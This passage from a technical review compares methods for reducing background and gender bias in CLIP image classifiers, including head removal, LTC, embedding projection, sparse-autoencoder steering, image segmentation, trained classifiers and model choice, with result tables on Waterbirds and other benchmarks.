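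Yeo and colleagues removed the same heads as on Waterbirds and measured accuracy on the 5,926 images of the hard set. The figures in brackets are the gaps they report between the easy and hard sets, in points.

| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% (21.1) | 66.1% (15.8) | 72.7% (14.7) |
| Heads chosen by text label | 52.6% (23.3) | 62.5% (19.4) | 71.4% (16.0) |
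| Full LTC | 55.2% (20.7) | 66.3% (15.6) | 73.8% (13.6) |

Removing location heads from ViT-L-14 was the edit that worked best on Waterbirds in 2023. Here it lowers accuracy by 3.6 points, or about 213 images, on the pictures where the background should mislead the model.

The larger gap doesn't show that the model now depends more on habitat. For each model, accuracy on the hard set plus the gap gives the same total in every row (75.9 for ViT-B-16, 81.9 for ViT-L-14 and 87.4 for ViT-H-14). So the gap must compare the edited model's accuracy on the hard set with the unedited model's accuracy on the easy set. If the edit also lowered accuracy on the easy set, the edited model's own gap could be unchanged or even smaller, and the loss on the hard set would come from general damage to the model.

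General damage is plausible because this task is so different from Waterbirds. Waterbirds has only two classes, so water behind a landbird is evidence for the one wrong answer. Among the 1,000 classes here, grass behind a polar bear may favor the wrong animal, but it also helps to rule out ships, kitchen appliances and many other classes. Removing location heads discards both the misleading and the useful evidence, and may also discard some information about the animals themselves.

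LTC avoids the loss but gains little. On ViT-L-14, where it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 30 points, it improves accuracy by only 0.2 points, or about 12 images. The gain is 0.4 points on ViT-B-16 and 1.1 on ViT-H-14. LTC's edit is also narrower, since on ViT-L-14 it ablates only L23H14 and strengthens two other heads.

Only the ablated heads came unchanged from Waterbirds. Yeo and colleagues adapted the injection step to the new task. They used the easy set to find the class that CLIP most often confuses with each animal, then asked GPT-4o how the two differ visually. When CLIP's initial answer belongs to one of these pairs, LTC strengthens the corresponding features. The small gains could come entirely from this step. Yeo and colleagues don't report ablation alone on CounterAnimal, so it's unclear whether removing the Waterbirds heads helped, made no difference or did harm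 that injection offset.

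## When to use another method

Removing a head discards everything it contributes, including information needed for other tasks. Some alternatives remove less than a head, some edit the whole embedding or the image, and others train a classifier or replace the model. Depending on the method, the user may need to supply a name for the cue, images labelled by group, or the time and data for training.

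### Removing one direction from a head

Suppose a vector u of length 1 points in the direction in which a head's contribution c changes with the background. One can fix only that part of the contribution at its average:

c_new = c − ((c − c_avg) · u) u

Mean ablation replaces all of c with c_avg, while this formula leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

In this invented example, a head's contribution has two entries. The first is +0.04 over land and −0.04 over water, and the second is +0.02 for landbirds and −0.02 for waterbirds. The head's average is (0, 0). "Landbird" leads by the sum of the two entries plus 0.01 from everything else.

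| Image | Unedited | Whole head removed | Direction (1, 0) removed | Direction (0.92, 0.39) removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | +0.070, right | +0.010, right | +0.030, right | +0.012, right |
| Landbird on water | −0.010, wrong | +0.010, right | +0.030, right | +0.028, right |
| Waterbird on land | +0.030, wrong | +0.010, wrong | −0.010, right | −0.008, right |
| Waterbird on water | −0.050, right | +0.010, wrong | −0.010, right | +0.008, wrong |

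Removing the whole head makes the model classify every bird as a landbird, because this head was its only source of information about the species. Removing only the background direction gives four correct answers.

The last column shows the effect of removing a slightly wrong direction. One would get this direction by taking the difference between the head's average contributions over land and water images in the Waterbirds training set. Most land images there show landbirds, so the difference contains some species information, and removing this direction makes the model misclassify waterbirds on water. Comparing the backgrounds within each class would give (1, 0), but requires labels for both the bird and the background.

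Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, use a more general version of this edit. They find the principal components p₁, p₂ and so on of each head's contributions, which are the directions in which the contributions vary most, and give each one a trained weight:

c_new = λ₁ ((c − c_avg) · p₁) p₁ + λ₂ ((c − c_avg) · p₂) p₂ + …

A weight of 0 removes a direction, and a weight above 1 strengthens it. With about 43,000 such weights per task, covering the MLP blocks as well as the heads, ResiDual raised an OpenCLIP ViT-L model's average accuracy on ten datasets from 70% to 92%. A linear map trained on the finished embedding reached 91% with 590,000 weights. The largest difference was on photographs of house numbers, where ResiDual reached 86% and the linear map 75%. Basile and colleagues suggest that the finished embedding lacks features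 the house-number task needs. If so, editing inside the heads can recover information that editing the finished embedding cannot.

Waterbirds is not among the ten datasets, and the paper mentions fairness only as a possible future use. Training the weights on Waterbirds in the ordinary way might increase the model's reliance on the background, because the background predicts the class in 95% of the training images.

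### Suppressing sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of directions, called features, from a large dictionary, with most features inactive for any one input. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained such networks on the tokens of a ViT-B-32 model, turning 768 numbers per token into 49,152 possible features. They looked for features that were more active on images with the unwanted cue than on images without it, and set those features to zero as the model ran. Later layers therefore receive the edited tokens, whereas subtracting a head's direct effect leaves the input to later layers unchanged.

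The method needs background labels to choose the features and group labels to tune the threshold. Joseph and colleagues tuned it both strictly, looking for the best combination of overall and worst-group accuracy, and in a relaxed version that let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. On Waterbirds, the strict version raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%, and the relaxed version raised it to 36.6%.

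These are the best results from twelve layers and three types of autoencoder, but the relaxed result is unlikely to be due to chance, because suppressing random features in the same layers always left worst-group accuracy between 22.1% and 22.6%. Even so, 36.6% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

The method did better on written words, a more localised cue. Suppressing about 1% of the features raised accuracy on one set of typographic attacks from 66% to 72% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Someone who already has a trained autoencoder could try it on a cue like this, but there is little reason to train one for backgrounds.

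### Projecting the whole embedding

One can also remove a direction from the finished image embedding e, without looking for heads at all:

e_new = e − (e · u) u

Since e is a sum, this removes u from every term at once, including the MLP terms and any heads that an annotator would have missed. It also removes whatever species information lies along u, wherever it comes from. The same edit works on the text side, because

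(e − (e · u) u) · t = e · (t − (t · u) u)

for any class embedding t. With a single direction, editing the image and editing the class names therefore give the same dot products. The predictions can still differ if one rescales the edited text embeddings to length 1, since each class may need a different factor.

Two methods from 2023 build on this idea. RoboShot, by Adila and colleagues, uses a language model to identify concepts that are harmful or helpful for a task, then removes the harmful directions from the image embedding and amplifies the helpful ones. The method by Chuang and colleagues requires the user to name the cue. It starts from pairs of prompts that name the same class with opposite cues, such as a landbird on water and a landbird on land, then computes a matrix that brings the prompts in each pair closer together and applies it to the class embeddings.

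Yeo and colleagues tested both on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 (72.1) | 44.5 (72.3) | 50.3 (69.5) |
| Heads removed by text label | 62.3 (76.7) | 61.8 (78.5) | 58.7 (71.5) |
| RoboShot (image embedding) | 57.5 (63.0) | 70.5 (79.0) | 60.7 (71.6) |
| Chuang and colleagues (text embeddings) | 68.1 (73.3) | 73.3 (78.6) | 18.1 (41.9) |

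On ViT-L-14, both projections beat removing heads by about ten points. RoboShot's gain comes from the removal step. When Yeo and colleagues only amplified the helpful concepts, worst-group accuracy was 45.6%, 45.2% and 42.8% on the three models. But most of LTC's gain comes from strengthening.

The text method fails badly on ViT-H-14, where its average accuracy of 41.9% is lower than random guessing would give. If this is an average over test images, the edited model must recognise fewer than half of the landbirds, because they make up 78% of the test set and no group scores below 18.1%. The edit has apparently made the model predict "waterbird" far too often. Testing on a small labelled sample would reveal such a failure before anyone used the model.

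The choice of method is harder for gender bias. RoboShot slightly narrowed the accuracy gap in the ten most biased occupations but widened the average gap over all occupations on every model. Yeo and colleagues suspect that safeguards kept the language model from naming gender as a harmful concept. The text method narrowed the gap in the ten worst occupations to 36.2, 29.7 and 32.5 points on the three models, a lower gap on each than removing heads by label achieved. But in image search for such occupations, removing heads reduced the skew more than the text method on the two smaller models and about as much on the largest. On CounterAnimal, both projections lowered accuracy on animals in unusual habitats.

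Some newer methods also work on embeddings. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) proposes one that makes the embedding less sensitive to the background, and claims that this method beats all the baselines on Waterbirds. One of the paper's tests uses a ConvNeXt encoder, a convolutional network with no attention heads to remove. Another uses a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird. LTC could not locate heads with that version, because it needs images in which the bird and background don't match.

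Some methods called "zero-shot" still need labels. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses 56 training images from each of the four Waterbirds groups as references, including every training image of a waterbird on land. All 224 reference images need class and background labels.

### Editing the picture

If the cue lies outside the object of interest, one can change that part of the picture. Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, do this in four steps:

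1. The user names the target, such as "bird".
2. One pretrained model draws a box around the target, and a second finds its exact outline.
3. An optimiser changes the pixels outside the outline until the background is about equally similar to every class prompt.
4. CLIP classifies the original bird on the altered background.

The user doesn't have to know what the spurious cue is. On OpenAI's ViT-L-14, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.3% to 71.6% and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.2%. The smaller models gained less and lost average accuracy. ViT-B-16's worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4%, while its average fell from 79.8% to 74.8%.

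Wu and Cai also tested ViT-L-14 on only the cut-out bird, and worst-group accuracy was just 56.5%, so many errors remain without the original background. The blank surroundings may favour one class, or the model may be poor at recognising these birds, a problem that no method of background removal can fix.

The optimisation takes less than 70 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor, but it must run again for each image and each new list of classes. A head edit applies to every image without another search. Segmentation is also less well suited to reducing gender bias in occupation classification. Wu and Cai could separate hair from face when CLIP had to classify hair colour, but a doctor's coat and stethoscope are on the same person whose gender should not affect the result.

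### Training a classifier on top of CLIP

If labelled images are available, one can leave CLIP frozen and train a small network on its embeddings. Yeo and colleagues compared four ways of doing this on Waterbirds. The table again gives worst-group accuracy, with the average in brackets.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.2 (78.5) | 62.5 (86.3) | 56.2 (85.2) |
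| Contrastive adapters | 83.2 (86.9) | 83.7 (89.3) | 87.5 (91.3) |
| JTT | 72.3 (87.2) | 81.6 (90.9) | 85.7 (91.4) |
| JTT with LTC | 86.4 (91.2) | 89.6 (92.6) | 89.1 (92.8) |

Ordinary training lowers ViT-B-16's accuracy on its worst group below what it was without training (49.7%), because the classifier learns the shortcut in the training images. Contrastive adapters are small trained networks that adjust the embeddings to reduce differences between groups.

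JTT ("Just Train Twice") normally trains one model to find the difficult examples and a second model that sees those examples more often. Yeo and colleagues skip the first model, have CLIP predict which images show a bird on a mismatched background, and repeat those images 90 or 100 times. If the predictions were perfect on the standard training set, 240 mismatched images repeated 100 times would outnumber the 4,555 matched ones by more than five to one. This would reverse the link between bird and background, so the number of repetitions needs careful tuning.

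JTT with LTC trains the classifier first, then removes some heads and strengthens others when the classifier is used. This raises worst-group accuracy by 14.1, 8.0 and 3.4 points, and average accuracy also rises, so head edits can improve a trained classifier too. Yeo and colleagues don't report JTT with head removal alone, or with random heads, so the gain may come mostly from strengthening.

Group labels allow simpler training, such as retraining only the last layer. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists 92.9% for a ResNet-50 retrained this way, slightly above the method of Sagawa and colleagues. The paper's own edit, which uses neither bias labels nor training, raises a ResNet-18 from 45.9% to 63.8%. Retraining the last layer does not reliably reach 92.9%, however, and Wu and Cai report only 65.9% for a variant of it on CLIP's ViT-L-14.

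When text prompts work badly, even a plain classifier can be much more accurate. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) uses UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures in which the background and a nearby object are both spurious cues for the type of car. With text prompts, a CLIP ViT-L-14 had an accuracy of 50.0% overall and 0% on its worst group with both cues misleading. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 81.2% and 38.7%.

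A trained classifier recognises only the classes it was trained on, which is no loss for a fixed task such as sorting birds.

### Choosing a different model

Before repairing a model, it is worth checking whether a less biased one exists. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested 194 public models with text prompts on ImageNet, UrbanCars and CelebA. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious cue.

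Larger models tend to do better on ImageNet, but model size is less closely related to worst-group accuracy. Its rank correlation is 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. For training dataset size, the correlations are 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41, in the same order. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger models scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average. It rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13.

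The training data can make a large difference. ViT-H-14 models score 26.8% on the worst UrbanCars group when trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, 48.8% on LAION-2B and 84.8% on DFN-5B, a heavily filtered collection. Switching from the LAION model to the DFN model raises that score by 36 points and ImageNet accuracy from 77.9% to 83.4%. No head-removal experiment on Waterbirds gained as much, although the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

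Sarridis and colleagues attribute gains of up to 25 points to careful data selection, known as curation. That figure compares the averages of models trained on DFNDR-2B (78.7%) and CommonCrawl-2.5B (54.1%), but these models also differ in architecture. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B offer a closer comparison because both come from the same pool of web data and only DataComp-1B is filtered. Models trained on either dataset average 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the average is 81.1% with the filtered data and 52.7% with the unfiltered data. Curation can therefore help, but the benefit depends on the filter and the cue.

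The study doesn't cover Waterbirds or gender bias in occupations, so a user should test a few models on their own task. SigLIP's ViT-SO400M-14 at 384-pixel resolution is a reasonable first candidate. It scores 86.4% on the worst group in UrbanCars and 89.2% on the worst group in CelebA. The lists of heads to remove from OpenCLIP's models don't apply to a new model, so it would need its own search.

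### Comparing the options

As with the two measurements of the label-based edit, results from different papers are hard to compare because even the unedited models score differently. *BiPrompt* (2026), which adjusts both the visual and the text side at test time, reports a worst-group accuracy of 60.1% on Waterbirds for a CLIP ViT-L-14. This is a gain of 27.2 points, so the model started at about 33%, more than ten points below the other starting scores for this size of model. For ViT-B-32, starting scores range from 22.4% to 41.5%. Differences in prompts and model weights probably explain much of this variation. On UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues used prompts that name types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", and their LAION-trained ViT-L-14 scored 72.8% on its worst group, compared with 0% in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing*.

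For a fixed task with labelled groups, training on top of CLIP is the best-supported choice. Among methods that need no training, projection is worth trying first if the cue is easy to name, and segmentation if the cue lies outside the object. Removing heads makes the most sense when the classes keep changing, when the embeddings are used for image search, or when the user wants to know which part of the model carries the cue.

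The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent. Gains are comparable only between rows with the same model and source.

| Method | What it needs | Before → after | Model and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed by text label | A person to read the labels | 44.5 → 61.8 | OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, Yeo and colleagues |
| Full LTC | Class and background labels, phrases from a language model | 44.5 → 74.6 | Same |
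| RoboShot | Concepts from a language model | 44.5 → 70.5 | Same |
| Text projection | A name for the cue | 44.5 → 73.3 | Same, but 50.3 → 18.1 on ViT-H-14 |
| Contrastive adapters | Training, group labels for validation | 44.5 → 83.7 | Same |
| JTT | Training, predicted groups | 44.5 → 81.6 | Same |
| JTT with LTC | Training, predicted groups, phrases from a language model | 44.5 → 89.6 | Same |
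| SegDebias | A name for the target, two extra models | 45.3 → 71.6 | OpenAI ViT-L-14, Wu and Cai |
| Autoencoder features | A trained autoencoder, background and group labels | 22.4 → 36.6 | ViT-B-32, relaxed version, Joseph and colleagues |
| ResiDual | Training with class labels | Not tested | Ten other datasets, Basile and colleagues |
| Different model | A test on the user's own task | Not tested | CelebA and UrbanCars only, Sarridis and colleagues |
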